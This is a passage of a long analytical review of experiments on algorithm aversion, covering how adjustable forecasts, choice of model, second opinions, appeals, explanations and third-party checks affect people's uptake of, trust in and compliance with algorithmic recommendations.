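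This result makes the phrase "overcoming algorithm aversion" somewhat misleading. Control seems to make people more willing to commit to any outside forecast they know is imperfect. At both levels of control, participants were also more willing to use the algorithm's forecasts than the other person's, so a specific dislike of algorithms cannot explain why so many refused the algorithm's fixed forecasts.

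### Higher uptake without better forecasts

The air-passenger experiment appears only in the working paper's main text. Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to rank individual American states from 1 to 50 by the number of airline passengers who departed from them in 2011. Participants saw each state's name, its number of major airports, and its ranks for population, number of counties, household income and spending on domestic travel. The model's predictions were off by 4.3 ranks on average. Participants knew which state they were judging and could draw on other knowledge, such as the size of Atlanta's airport, so this task gave them a little more room to improve on the model.

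Uptake followed the earlier pattern, at 47% for the fixed model, 75% when people could move each forecast by up to five ranks, and 77% when they could replace ten of the 20 forecasts. But people who could replace ten forecasts were no more accurate as a group than people offered the fixed model. The group with the five-rank cap was slightly more accurate than the fixed-model group, but the difference did not meet the usual standard for statistical significance. Only the people who saw every forecast and could use it freely did clearly better than the fixed-model group.

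The researchers found two causes for the poor result with replacement. Users made large changes to the ten forecasts they could alter, averaging 4.17 ranks, compared with 1.83 ranks per forecast under the cap. People who declined the adjustable model were also less accurate than those who declined the fixed one, with errors of 9.02 and 7.70 ranks respectively. The researchers suggest that people who turn down even an adjustable model may be careless forecasters.

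From these figures, we can roughly reconstruct how a 30-point rise in uptake could leave accuracy unchanged. For a group of 100 people, we assume that anyone who would accept the fixed model would also accept the adjustable one.

- 47 people use the model under either design. With the fixed model they miss by 4.3 ranks.
- 30 people use it only if they can replace forecasts. For the two averages above to be consistent, these people must miss by about 6.7 ranks on their own.
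- 23 people refuse it under either design and miss by 9.02 ranks.

For the whole group to do equally well under both designs, people who use the adjustable model must miss by about 5.2 ranks. The 30 new users then improve by 1.5 ranks each, while the 47 who would have used the model anyway get worse by 0.9 each, and the two effects cancel. The design is almost exactly at the break-even point derived earlier.

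The reconstruction also suggests that people who accept the model only when they can adjust its forecasts are better forecasters than those who refuse it either way, so the model can improve their forecasts less. This is consistent with the researchers' explanation that those who refused were careless.

In another supplementary experiment in the working paper, replacement similarly raised uptake but not accuracy. The researchers concluded that limiting the size of changes may be better than limiting their number, and they used only size limits in the main experiments that followed. The main text of the published article covers replacement only in the laboratory experiment, where it did improve accuracy, so readers could easily think that the two kinds of limit work equally well.

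A limit on the number of changes helps people who can tell which forecasts need changing, but does little to restrain anyone else. It suited the planner who knew about one special order, because she needed to make only one large change. In the air-passenger experiment, participants who chose the model replaced an average of 7.44 of their 20 forecasts, and few of them could have had good information about that many states.

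### Satisfaction and later choices

In all of these experiments, people chose whether to use the model before they had seen it make a mistake. This was a serious gap, because Dietvorst and colleagues had found in 2015 that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. Their last experiment therefore had two rounds of ten forecasts of student scores, with feedback between the rounds.

In the first round, participants could not opt out of the model. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to use its forecasts unchanged, a quarter to adjust the forecasts by up to ten percentiles, and a quarter to use the forecasts however they liked. Participants rated their satisfaction with the method and their confidence in it, and then learned their average error and their earnings. For the second round, they chose between forecasting alone, using the model unchanged, and using an adjustable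 version, which limited changes to ten percentiles for some participants and set no limit for others.

People who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied than people with the binding model, but not significantly more confident. The cap made no detectable difference to satisfaction. But the binding model had the lowest average error and free use the highest, and the difference was significant. People had little financial reason to notice this difference, as the average bonus was 19 cents with the binding model and 18 cents with free use.

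After feedback showed them the model's errors, more than 80% of each group still chose to use the model in some form for the second round, most often an adjustable version. People who had worked under a cap were about as likely to choose it again (53%) as people with free use were to choose free use again (51%).

Among people who had been able to adjust forecasts in the first round, 30% chose the model with no adjustments, compared with 12% of those who had used the binding model. Having had control apparently made people more willing to give it up. Total uptake was high in every group, and earlier control did not clearly increase it.

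Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation. People with the binding model only watched its forecasts and made none themselves, so they received no feedback on their own ability. The others made ten forecasts and may have discovered how hard it was to guess students' scores. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by having the binding group make practice forecasts and then telling them how they had done.

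The working paper also claims that control makes people more tolerant of errors. Dietvorst and colleagues compared ratings before and after feedback, and found that satisfaction and confidence fell significantly only among people with the binding model. But before giving the second rating, participants had also learned about two other methods they might use in the next round. Those with the binding model may have become less happy with it just because they found out that an adjustable version existed. The published article omits this analysis and drops the claim about tolerance from its abstract, so it is safer not to treat the claim as established.

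The second round gives the series' clearest figures on accuracy.

| Method chosen for the second round | Average error in percentiles | Average distance from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Model with a ten-percentile cap | 17.90 | 5.04 |
| Model unchanged | 18.20 | 0 |
| Free use of the model's forecasts | 20.25 | 7.67 |
| Own forecasts alone | 24.50 | 14.72 |

People chose their own methods, so differences between rows may partly reflect differences between people. This selection does not affect the estimate of the cap's effect, because people were randomly offered an adjustable version with or without a limit. Those offered the capped version made smaller errors overall and earned more than those offered free use. Capped adjustments also did not detectably reduce the model's accuracy, as the difference between 17.90 and 18.20 is well within what chance could produce.

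### Bike rentals and a visible model

Apart from Cheng and Chouldechova's replication, which also tested process control, the closest independent test is Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues' *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025). They registered their plan in advance and recruited paid participants through the website Prolific. The final sample of 280 people used the time of day, the type of day and the weather to predict how many bikes customers would rent in a given hour. Rentals ranged from 0 to 1,000 and averaged 190. Participants knew that the model's predictions were off by about 80. They could earn a bonus of up to £5.

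Roughly a third of the participants could choose whether to use a fixed model. Another third could choose whether to use a model whose predictions they could adjust by up to 50 bikes. The rest saw every prediction and could use it however they liked. Relative to the model's average error, the 50-bike cap is about as loose as the ten-percentile cap in the student task, so the experiment does not show whether a very tight cap would have worked as well.

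Bohlen and colleagues also varied whether people could see how the model worked. They used a generalised additive model, which starts from a base figure and adds a separate contribution for each factor:

predicted rentals = base + f1(temperature) + f2(humidity) + f3(time of day) + …

Each f can be drawn on a chart as a curve or a set of bars that anyone can read. The temperature chart, for example, shows how many rentals the model adds or subtracts at each temperature. Half of the participants saw these charts, and the other half knew only which factors the model used.

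Control had nearly the same effect as in the earlier online experiments. Uptake was 73.9% with the cap and 51.1% with the fixed model. Average errors, in bikes, were as follows:

| Design | Charts shown | No charts | All participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model, optional | 121.6 | 137.0 | 128.3 |
| Cap of 50 bikes, optional | 105.8 | 113.4 | 109.5 |
| Free use | 96.6 | 102.7 | 100.0 |

Both forms of control produced significantly lower errors than the fixed optional model, and the difference between the cap and free use was not significant. But all of these groups did worse than the model alone. Even the best overall average error, 100, was 25% above the model's error of about 80. If the bike company could use the model's predictions directly, it would have no reason on these figures to let people like these participants change them.

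The group averages also hide a large difference between users and non-users. If people who accepted the fixed model missed by 80, the others in that group must have missed by about 179 to produce the average of 128.3. If people who declined the capped model also missed by about 179, those who used it missed by about 85. On this estimate, their forecasts were nearly as good as the model's and considerably better than those of the free-use group. The capped group did worse overall only because a quarter of its members refused the model and forecast badly without it, whereas everyone in the free-use group had to see the model's predictions.

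Bohlen and colleagues observe that 68 participants beat the model and that 67 of them had access to its predictions. They take this as a sign that people who see a model's predictions can find and correct its weaknesses. But chance could produce much the same result, because someone who makes small random changes to the model's 20 predictions will beat it nearly half of the time. It would be better to test whether the same people beat the model again on 20 new cases.

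Showing the charts had little effect on uptake, which was 63.9% with them and 60.2% without. Errors were lower with charts in all three designs, but the overall difference was not significant. The sample was too small to show whether transparency helps. The researchers calculated that they would have needed 1,289 participants to detect an effect on accuracy as small as the one they saw, and the margin of error on the uptake difference is about 14 percentage points.

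The charts may also have been a weak explanation. Participants saw them before they knew they would have to decide whether to use the model, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone studied them. Charts of the model's general behaviour also don't show why it predicts 340 rentals for a particular Tuesday evening, and users have to accept or change individual predictions like that one.

Explanations may matter more for what people do after they start using a model. In Feddersen's sales-forecasting experiment, transparency reduced the total amount of adjustment. He suggests that people who see only a forecast may feel obliged to change it because the screen gives them nothing else to do. This could also explain some of the adjustments in the student-score and bike-rental experiments. Participants whose whole task is to fill in 20 boxes might feel that they have done no work if they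 leave the model's number in each one.

### The size of the effect and its limits

Across five experiments, uptake of the capped model varied much less than uptake of the fixed one.

| Experiment | Fixed model | Capped model | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student scores, laboratory | 32% | 76% | 44 |
| Student scores, online, ten-percentile cap | 47% | 71% | 24 |
| Student scores, supplementary experiment | 46% | 69% | 23 |
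| Air passengers | 47% | 75% | 28 |
| Bike rentals | 51% | 74% | 23 |

The laboratory result is the outlier, mainly because so few people there accepted the fixed model. For online populations like these, a rise of about 25 points is more realistic than 44. That is still large compared with the effect of most attempts to reduce algorithm aversion. *Interaction Context is Key*, a meta-analysis of 32 experimental studies, found an average effect of 0.23 standard deviations across all kinds of intervention, and 0.55 for those that change the setting in which people and algorithms interact. Converted to standard deviations by a common method, the bike-rental result is also about 0.55 and the laboratory result about 1.05.

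Because participants were randomly assigned, the difference in uptake is an effect of the design. But the experiments measured a single decision, made before use and covering every forecast in the set. An office worker with a forecasting tool can accept its figures in March, ignore them in April and return to them when she is busy. The longest of these experiments had two rounds in one sitting, so they can't show whether people still use an adjustable model after six months of seeing its mistakes and their own.

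People who declined the model in these experiments never saw its forecasts. In many workplaces, the forecast stays on the screen whether or not anyone has agreed to use it, and results from the free-use groups suggest that just seeing it prevents many of the largest errors. Where people who reject a model can still see its forecasts, they will probably forecast better than the non-users in these experiments did, so persuading them to use the model by giving them control will improve accuracy less than it did here.

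The stakes were low, particularly in the online student-score experiments. An average error of 18 percentiles earned 20 cents and an error of 24 earned 10 cents, so choosing the worse method cost a typical participant about 10 cents. Higher stakes could make people follow the model more closely or less. Someone who will have to explain unsold coats might follow it for protection, or insist on her own forecast because she will take the blame. Participants did not have to answer to a manager or live with the consequences of a bad forecast.

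Dietvorst and colleagues say that research with professional forecasters would be especially informative, and they expect that tight caps on adjustments may not help people who have important information that the model lacks. Such caps could also affect whether these people accept the system. A planner who has just heard that a customer cancelled a third of next month's orders needs to cut the forecast by far more than a small cap permits. If the system stops her, she may well go back to her own spreadsheet, even though students and online workers were content to adjust forecasts of strangers' test scores by only two points.

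## Experiments with other kinds of control

Besides changing a forecast, a planner could choose the model before it makes any forecasts, adjust how it behaves, ask a colleague before accepting a recommendation, or appeal once a decision has taken effect. Some of these options would give her control without changing an accurate model's forecasts. If these options raised uptake as much as adjustable forecasts do, an organisation could give people control without letting them make good recommendations worse.

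### Choosing the model or its inputs

Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control*, tested process control alongside decision control. They repeated Dietvorst and colleagues' adjustable-forecast experiment with participants from Mechanical Turk and Prolific, and added groups with process control, who could choose which algorithm would be trained to make the predictions or change the factors it would use. Some participants had both kinds of control.

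Letting users choose the algorithm reduced algorithm aversion, but letting them change the inputs did not. Having both process control and decision control reduced it no more than having one of them. The replication only partly confirmed the benefit of adjustable forecasts, and the researchers noted problems with reproducing such results. They discuss the difficulty of repeating experiments with online workers in an earlier workshop paper, *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration*.

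The partial failure matters because nearly all the evidence for adjustable forecasts comes from a single research team. Dietvorst and colleagues found the effect on Mechanical Turk and Bohlen and colleagues found it on Prolific, so the failure doesn't mean that the effect is absent on these websites. Replications of this result can easily be too small. If control raises uptake from 32% to 76%, as in the laboratory, about 16 people per group give an 80% chance of detecting the increase. A rise from 47% to 71%, as in the online experiment, requires about 62 per group for the same chance. An experimenter who recruited 16 per group based on the laboratory figures would miss the smaller effect about 70% of the time.

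The result for inputs is surprising because most people have some opinion about whether family income should count in predicting a student's test score, but few have one about which training algorithm is better. If people wanted process control to use what they know, changing the inputs should have appealed to them more. Perhaps choosing an algorithm gives people the say they want, while removing a factor makes them worry that they have damaged the model.

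The evidence does not yet show that choosing an algorithm works better than changing inputs, because two effects of similar size can fall on opposite sides of the threshold for statistical significance. For example, with 100 people per group and 50% uptake of a fixed model, a 15-point rise would be significant and a 12-point rise would not. Ranking the two kinds of process control reliably would require comparing them directly. Changing inputs also covers only some of the ways people can contribute to a model. A firm could use its workers' forecasts as an input, which would give them influence over each recommendation.

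People who choose an algorithm may also learn something about how it works, but this probably isn't why they become more willing to use it. In Bohlen and colleagues' bike-rental experiment, showing people how the model worked increased uptake far less than letting them adjust its predictions.

Feddersen cites research in which process control, in this case over the choice of forecasting model and its settings, increased users' satisfaction and reduced their later adjustments. He adds that people don't always pick the best model but are often good at avoiding the worst.

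This ability may be enough to make offering a choice of models worthwhile. Suppose a firm has three models with average errors of 17.5, 18.5 and 20, and people who decline to use a model have an average error of 25. If the firm offered only the best model, 47% of people would use it. If it offers all three and people choose among them at random, users' average error is 18.7, and about 56% of people must use a model before the whole group's average error falls below what it would be with the best model alone. If users avoid the worst model and split evenly between the other two, their average error is 18, and the share needed falls to just over 50%. The firm can also limit users' errors by not offering poor models.

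Choosing a model does not help someone who has information about one particular case. The planner who knows about a special order still needs to change the forecast for that product, because none of the general-purpose models on the list accounts for the order. Process control and decision control are therefore useful for different things, even though Cheng and Chouldechova found that combining them did not further reduce aversion. There may also have been little aversion left to reduce. In the earlier experiments, between 24% and 32% of people declined even a model with capped adjustments, and some of them may not have wanted to use any model.

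### Control over an AI partner

McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, gave people control over an AI that worked beside them. Participants played a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which the person and the AI each controlled a chef in a shared kitchen. The chefs put three onions in a pot, let the soup cook, put it in a dish and delivered it. Both players got the same reward for each delivery. Before a round began, the person chose settings that affected how the AI played. The AI made no recommendations for the person to accept or reject.

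The researchers trained the AI with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. They added further rewards to the one for delivering a dish:

total reward = game reward + rewards for the AI's own deliveries, onions and plating

Each kind of action has a weight, which determines how much the action adds to the reward or subtracts from it. The researchers drew new weights at random for each training game and included them in the AI's inputs, so the AI learned to play differently under different weights. A player can then control the AI by setting a weight to 1 ("Encourage"), 0 ("Neutral") or −1 ("Discourage").

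This training produced a better partner even when people had no control over the AI's settings. In the first experiment, 59 people played with both the new AI, whose settings were hidden and neutral, and an AI trained in the standard way, by playing with copies of itself. In four of the five kitchen layouts, teams with the new AI delivered significantly more dishes, and people also preferred it as a partner.

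The second experiment, with 116 people, tested the effect of player control. Each person played with three versions of the new AI in each of two layouts. In the first version, the player chose one setting for delivering and plating dishes and another for putting onions in the pot. The second version showed random settings that the player could not change, and the third had random settings that the player could not see. After every round, players rated their partner on a 21-point scale.

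The table shows how much each feature raised the ratings, compared with hidden settings. The figures for the two versions hold the score constant.

| Feature | Predictable | Effective | Enjoyable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings shown but fixed | 1.76 | 0.39 (not significant) | 0.18 (not significant) |
| Settings chosen by the player | 2.09 | 1.55 | 1.39 |
| One more dish delivered | 0.90 | 1.25 | 1.23 |

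Most of the gain in predictability came from displaying the settings, but players found the AI significantly more effective and enjoyable only when they could choose the settings. Control raised these two ratings slightly more than an extra delivered dish did. In a final round in each layout, players could pick any of the three partners. After adjusting for scores, the researchers estimated that players would choose the controllable partner most of the time in every layout.

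The analyses hold the team's score constant, so they don't show that control raised it. Control also can't have caused the higher scores in the first experiment, because nobody in it could change the settings.

The settings players chose for the final round suggest that many did not use control to get the highest score. In three layouts, they tended to encourage one behaviour and discourage the other, although different settings would have scored at least as well on average. In a fourth, they were split between two combinations that both scored below the best. In the fifth, where the AI had to do all the cooking and delivering, the great majority sensibly encouraged everything.

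McDonald and Gonzalez interpret these choices as some evidence that people value predictability over performance. An AI that mostly handles onions is easier to work around than one that may do anything. Players received a bonus for each dish, so they may have been giving up money for predictability. But they may not have known which settings were best, since two controls with three levels each give nine combinations, and players had only three rounds with the controllable partner in each layout before making their final choice.

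Players might also have liked the controllable partner because it had the settings they wanted, rather than because they had chosen those settings. The researchers adjusted for the average effect of each combination of settings, but one player may love a partner that handles only onions and another may hate it. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) makes a similar comparison, between participants who chose who would select the information used to train an AI and participants who were assigned a method at random. An experimenter could separate the effect of choosing from the effect of getting the preferred settings by asking everyone which settings they want, then giving those settings to some people without telling them that their answer had any influence. If those people were as satisfied as people who knew they were in control, the benefit would come from getting what they wanted.

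### Settings that do nothing

Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) studied control settings for a social media feed, including some that did not work. People were more satisfied with the feed when it had settings, whether or not the settings worked. The researchers called this a placebo effect.

The finding shows that satisfaction is poor evidence that a control is useful, because people may report liking a system with settings even if the settings do nothing. To measure the benefit of real control, experimenters need both a group with no settings and a group whose settings do nothing. Most experiments described so far lack the second group. The closest is the group with the two-percentile cap in the student-score task. Its control was real but very slight, and it still raised uptake.

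Letting users choose an algorithm could work in a similar way. If two algorithms make almost identical forecasts, giving users a real choice between them could raise uptake with almost no loss of accuracy.

Fake controls are less likely to satisfy people who can see that the controls don't work. McDonald and Gonzalez asked players whether their partner had followed its settings. Players gave higher ratings for effectiveness and enjoyment to partners that seemed to follow them, and this mattered more when the players had chosen the settings themselves. It is hard to check whether a setting has changed a social media feed, because nobody knows what the feed would otherwise have contained. In the kitchen game, a player who has discouraged the AI from delivering dishes can see if it carries one anyway. Forecasters can check even more easily because they know what number they typed.

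A fake control also stops people from correcting the system's mistakes. Users may even stop reporting errors because they think they have already dealt with them. An employer might then blame an employee for results she had no power to change.

### Second opinions on request

Users can also have control over the advice they see before deciding. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports three experiments on Mechanical Turk in which people decided whether film reviews of 280 to 300 words were positive or negative. An AI's recommendation appeared beside each review. Participants always made the final decision, and the experiments varied only their access to a second opinion.

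In the first experiment, with 428 people, some participants always saw another person's judgement as well as the AI's. They accepted fewer wrong recommendations but rejected more correct ones, especially when the other person often disagreed with the AI. Their accuracy did not change significantly, but they took longer to decide and became more confident in the decisions they got right. The second experiment, with 516 people, had similar results whether the researchers attributed the second opinion to a person or to another AI. The researchers concluded that the content of the second opinion mattered more than its source.

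In an invented example, an AI is right on 80 of 100 reviews, and a second adviser, whose mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, is right on 70. The adviser disagrees with the AI on 14 of the 20 reviews that the AI gets wrong, but also on 24 of the 80 that it gets right. A person who switches from the AI's answer whenever the adviser disagrees will correct 14 mistakes but make 24 new ones, so her accuracy will fall from 80% to 70%. Lu and colleagues similarly found that a key reason second opinions did not help more was that they often disagreed with correct recommendations.

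Asking only about doubtful cases could avoid this problem. Suppose the same person asks for a second opinion on ten reviews that the AI gets wrong and ten that it gets right. She can expect to correct seven mistakes and introduce three new ones, which raises her accuracy to 84%. But this requires some sense of when the AI is wrong. If she asks about 20 reviews at random, the AI will be wrong on only four of them, and her accuracy will fall by about two percentage points.

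In the third experiment, with 336 people, some participants could request a second opinion. As in the first two experiments, participants with this option showed less over-reliance and more under-reliance overall, but their decisions did not take longer. Those who requested at least one second opinion showed less over-reliance than similar people without the option, and did not show more under-reliance, but only when the second opinions agreed with the AI relatively often.

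This result deserves less weight than the result for the whole group, because participants chose whether to ask, and those who did may have been more careful in ways that are hard to adjust for. An organisation that adds a second-opinion button will also have employees who never press it, so the experiment's best estimate of the effect across its staff is the result for everyone who had the button. That result does not show an improvement in appropriate reliance.

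### Appeals after the decision

An appeal lets someone challenge a decision after it has taken effect. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: Ex-Post Human-in-the-Loop Appeal Process*, Xia, Tomaino and colleagues (2023) argue that human oversight before a decision reaches the person it affects compromises the benefits of the algorithm. With appeals, by contrast, the algorithm can settle routine cases automatically, and a human steps in only when someone objects.

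Appeals can be an efficient way to find mistakes because the person affected often has information that the algorithm lacks. For example, suppose an algorithm decides 1,000 benefit claims. It wrongly refuses 60, wrongly approves 40 and correctly refuses 240. Half of the people who were wrongly refused file an appeal, as do 20 of those who were correctly refused. A human reviewer decides appeals correctly 90% of the time.

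The reviewer corrects 27 of the 30 wrongful refusals she sees and wrongly reverses two of the 20 correct ones, so the total number of mistakes falls from 100 to 75. If she had decided all 1,000 claims herself with the same accuracy, she would have made 100 mistakes and done 20 times as much work. Appeals help here because 60% of the cases that reach her are mistakes, compared with 10% of all claims.

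In the same example, appeals miss the 40 wrongful approvals, which nobody contests, and the 30 wrongful refusals that people accept. Some of these 30 people may not know that they can appeal, or may find the process too difficult. A system that relies on appeals will therefore correct more mistakes for people who are able to complain than for those who aren't. It will also tend to become more generous, since almost every successful appeal turns a refusal into an approval.

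An appeal gives control to the person affected by the decision, whereas adjustable forecasts give it to the person using the system. Procedural fairness could matter more for appeals, and a claimant may be more willing to accept an algorithm if she knows a human would hear her appeal, even if she never makes one. An experimenter could test this by telling some people that appeals rarely succeed and seeing whether acceptance stays high.

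The right to appeal is less useful when a decision does harm before anyone can review it. A bank can approve a loan a week after wrongly refusing it, but by then the applicant may have lost the house she wanted to buy.

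## Experiments on control, explanations and compliance

Many organisations explain a system's recommendations to employees instead of letting them make changes. Suppose hotel software recommends £140 for a room and shows that a conference in town added £25 and a forecast of rain took off £10. The explanation gives the manager a reason to accept the price. But if she knows the conference has been cancelled, she needs to be able to change the price to correct the mistake. If she can change the price but sees no explanation, she might take off another £10 for the rain without knowing that the software has already done so.

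*Decision control and explanations in human-AI collaboration* (Westphal, Vössing and colleagues, 2023) reports three experiments that let users adjust a system's recommendations and offered explanations of its reasoning. Control increased users' trust in the system, their sense of understanding it and their compliance with its recommendations. Explanations helped users retrace the system's reasoning but made the task more complex, and their value depended on how well the user could handle complex tasks. The researchers concluded that explanations may harm compliance and users' view of the system unless tailored to the user. The abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so it does not show how much more an organisation would gain from control.

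Control improved perceived understanding, which is odd because being able to change a price doesn't show people how the software calculated it. Perhaps people who can adjust a recommendation examine it more closely, or they may just feel that they understand a system better when they have some power over it. Asking people to predict the system's next recommendation would be a stricter test of understanding.

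### How explanations can help some users and hinder others

Reinhard, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 107 experimental studies in *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction*. They list Westphal's study among those that found no effect of explanations on trust, and they report no significant trend in compliance across its explanation conditions. These results are consistent with explanations helping some people and hindering others.

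Suppose an explanation raises compliance by ten percentage points among people who handle complex tasks easily and lowers it by ten points among everyone else. In an evenly split sample, the average effect is zero. Compliance rises by six points if 80% of the sample handles such tasks easily, and falls by six if only 20% does. Westphal and colleagues suggest that the separate effects they found may help explain why earlier studies disagreed.

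Experimenters can randomly assign explanations but not cognitive ability. People with high ability may also be better educated or more patient, and either could be the reason that explanations help them. Giving people the same explanation in a short and a long form would test the role of complexity more directly. If complexity is the problem, the short form should most help people who struggle with the long one.

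Adjusting a recommendation may take less effort than reading an explanation, unless users have as much to adjust as some of Feddersen's forecasters did. Reinhard and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Rader and colleagues in which explaining why a system produced a result could reduce people's sense of control over it.

The evidence on uptake also favours control, as charts of how the bike-rental model worked had little effect on how many people chose it.

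### Complying with a recommendation that one can change

If compliance means how closely a manager's price matches the recommended one, a manager who changes the recommended price can still comply to a degree. Whether control raises compliance then depends on how researchers measure the match.

Suppose software recommends a price of £100 to three managers. Under one design they must accept it or set their own, and under the other they can adjust it.

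| Manager's own price | Final price if she must accept or reject | Final price if she can adjust |
|---|---|---|
| £96 | £100 | £98 |
| £90 | £100 | £95 |
| £60 | £60 | £80 |

If only exact matches count, control reduces compliance from two managers in three to none. If any price within £10 of the recommendation counts, compliance is two in three with or without control. But control reduces the average distance from the recommendation from £13.33 to £9, so by that measure it increases compliance. An increase in exact matches would be the strongest evidence that control increases compliance, because people who can adjust a price have more ways to miss an exact match.

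Partial compliance is also less useful for some decisions than for others. A manager who moves a price halfway towards the recommended one has used some of the software's information. But half the recommended dose of a drug may give a patient none of the benefit, and a doctor deciding whether to operate can't partly comply.

*The Impact of Direct and Third-Party Control* (Zysk, Markus and colleagues, 2026) describes Westphal's high-control condition as similar to the low-control condition in its own experiment, where participants saw a recommendation and could then enter any answer they liked. By this description, Westphal's high-control users received ordinary advice. Westphal's comparison group must have had some way to depart from the recommendation, since control can't raise compliance with a binding one.

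If those users could only accept or reject the recommendation, the result is consistent with the student-score experiment. In that experiment, people who could use the model's forecasts freely probably made final forecasts closer to the model's, on average, than people offered a model whose forecasts they couldn't change.

### Control by the user and by a third party

A user may be satisfied if somebody else controls the system on her behalf. The psychologist Albert Bandura called this proxy agency. For example, an airline passenger can't inspect the engines, but she may be willing to board because an engineer has inspected them.

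Zysk and colleagues compared this kind of control with control by the user. They asked 181 people (average age 30, 72% women) to imagine leading a team with a vacancy. Participants read a job profile and rated how well three applicants fitted it. After each first rating, they saw a recommendation and entered a final rating, which let the researchers calculate a weight of advice. Participants believed they were using real software called TalentMatchPro, but the researchers had written all its recommendations in advance.

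| Group | Arrangement | Participants | Average weight of advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low control | The software made the recommendation | 46 | 0.06 |
| Direct control | Participants first set the software's priorities and chose some of the information it would use | 44 | 0.30 |
| Third-party use | The recommendation came from a colleague who had used the software | 47 | 0.25 |
| Third-party verification | An experienced colleague had checked the software's recommendations | 44 | 0.33 |

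All four groups could enter any final rating, so everyone had full decision control. The researchers' "direct control" is therefore process control, and the experiment tested whether it has any further effect when people can already ignore the recommendation.

Only verification had a statistically significant effect compared with low control. It raised the weight of advice by 0.27, with a p-value of 0.011. The significance threshold was 0.0125 instead of the usual 0.05 because the researchers made four comparisons. Direct control raised the weight of advice by 0.24, but its p-value of 0.023 was above the threshold.

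The averages for direct control and a colleague's check differed by only 0.03, and direct control did not differ significantly from the two third-party groups combined. The results therefore don't show that a colleague's check works and direct control doesn't. With fewer than 50 people in each group, the margin of error on either increase is about 0.20, so both effects could be small or large.

The low-control group's average of 0.06 also looks suspiciously low. The other three groups gave the recommendations roughly the weight people usually give to advice. The low-control group's scores had a standard deviation of 0.64. With the same average, scores between 0 and 1 could have a standard deviation of at most about 0.24, so some participants must have averaged below 0 or above 1.

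A few extreme scores could account for the whole difference between the groups. Suppose that, on a 100-point scale, a participant rates an applicant at 60, sees a recommendation of 61 and then lowers her rating to 54. Her weight of advice for that applicant is −6. If she ignores the other two recommendations, her average is −2. Five participants like her would lower the average of a group of 46 from 0.30 to 0.05. Repeating the analysis with scores limited to between 0 and 1 would show whether the result depends on such participants.

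The overall difference between the four groups was only just significant (p = 0.041). The figures reported for that test imply 187 participants, six more than the final sample. This may be a minor slip, but six people could matter when a result is so close to the threshold.

The direct-control settings did nothing, and participants learned this only at the end. Any increase in that group must have come from their belief that they had control, as with the fake settings for a social media feed. Zysk and colleagues suggest that direct control may have been less persuasive because the settings had no real effect. A participant who asked the software to put communication skills first might have noticed that it still favoured a poor communicator.

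Verification may have worked for a reason unrelated to control. An experienced colleague's check suggests that a recommendation is more likely to be right, which is a good reason to give it more weight. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could tell one group about the colleague's check and tell another that tests had found unchecked recommendations to be just as accurate. If both groups gave the recommendations the same weight, the benefit would come from the information about accuracy.

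The effect of the colleague who used the software was less certain. Zysk and colleagues suggest that participants may not have realised that he controlled it, or may not have trusted him to use it as they wished. Earlier studies they cite also found mixed effects of human involvement. Reis and colleagues (2024) found that people rated advice from a human who used AI no better than advice from AI alone, and worse than purely human advice. But Haupt and colleagues (2024) found that customers reacted more positively when a human was clearly in control of the AI.

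The experiment did not measure whether following the recommendations led to better hiring decisions. In a real company, a colleague's approval could do harm if the colleague hasn't read the applications, because the hiring manager would then give the software more weight even though nobody had checked its recommendations.

People might also give recommendations more weight at work than the participants did. Participants had to give their own rating before they saw the recommendation, and Zysk and colleagues cite evidence that people give recommendations much more weight when they see them before deciding.

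### Compliance with right and wrong recommendations

When compliance rises, users could be following more of the system's good recommendations, more of its bad ones, or both. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) separated these possibilities in an experiment with 272 people recruited on Prolific. Participants decided whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000 a year. Most participants also saw an AI's predictions, which were right in 32 cases and wrong in eight.

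Two people who each follow 32 of the 40 predictions have the same compliance rate, 80%, but their accuracy can differ. If one of them rejects only the eight wrong predictions, she gets all 40 cases right. If the other rejects eight correct predictions and accepts all the wrong ones, he gets 24 right, an accuracy of 60%, which is lower than the 80% he would have reached by following every prediction.

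All participants who had the AI's help made the final decision themselves, but each group received different information about its performance. One group saw only the AI's predictions. Another was also told that the AI was right 80% of the time, a third saw its confidence in each prediction, and a fourth saw how often it was right about similar people.

To produce the last of these figures, Behzad and colleagues trained a second model on the first one's mistakes. It was a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of simple questions. Its predictions of whether the first model would be right were correct only 66% of the time, on data where guessing would succeed half of the time, so its warnings were far from reliable.

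Even so, all three kinds of information improved people's decisions compared with having none. The AI's confidence and its record with similar people both helped users tell when to follow it, and the record seemed to help slightly more. The researchers deliberately made the AI's confidence and record both look good in half of the cases where it was wrong.

None of this information explained the AI's reasoning for a particular case. A user who has to accept or reject a prediction may benefit more from knowing how often the AI gets similar cases right than from knowing which facts it considered. The participants also found out after every decision whether they had been right, an advantage that many employees lack. A recruiter, for example, may never learn how a rejected applicant would have performed.

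### Reported trust and actual behaviour

Westphal and colleagues found that control raised both trust and compliance. Control could have affected each separately, so this does not show that people complied because they trusted the system more. A manager may even trust pricing software more because she can overrule it, and then overrule it often.

Researchers measure trust much more often than the ability to spot mistakes. Reinhard and colleagues found that 51 of the 107 studies measured trust in the system, 37 measured acceptance of its advice, and only seven measured whether people recognised wrong advice. A company that chose a design because studies found that it increased trust would usually not know whether employees would notice the system's errors.

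Trust ratings can also depend more on the person than on the design. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) compared different ways of organising a fact-checking decision. How the decision was organised did not affect people's trust in the AI, but people who were generally more trusting reported trusting it more. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), an experiment with 108 participants, trust was also fairly stable across several ways of explaining the AI's advice. An experimenter who measures only trust could therefore miss an effect on decisions.

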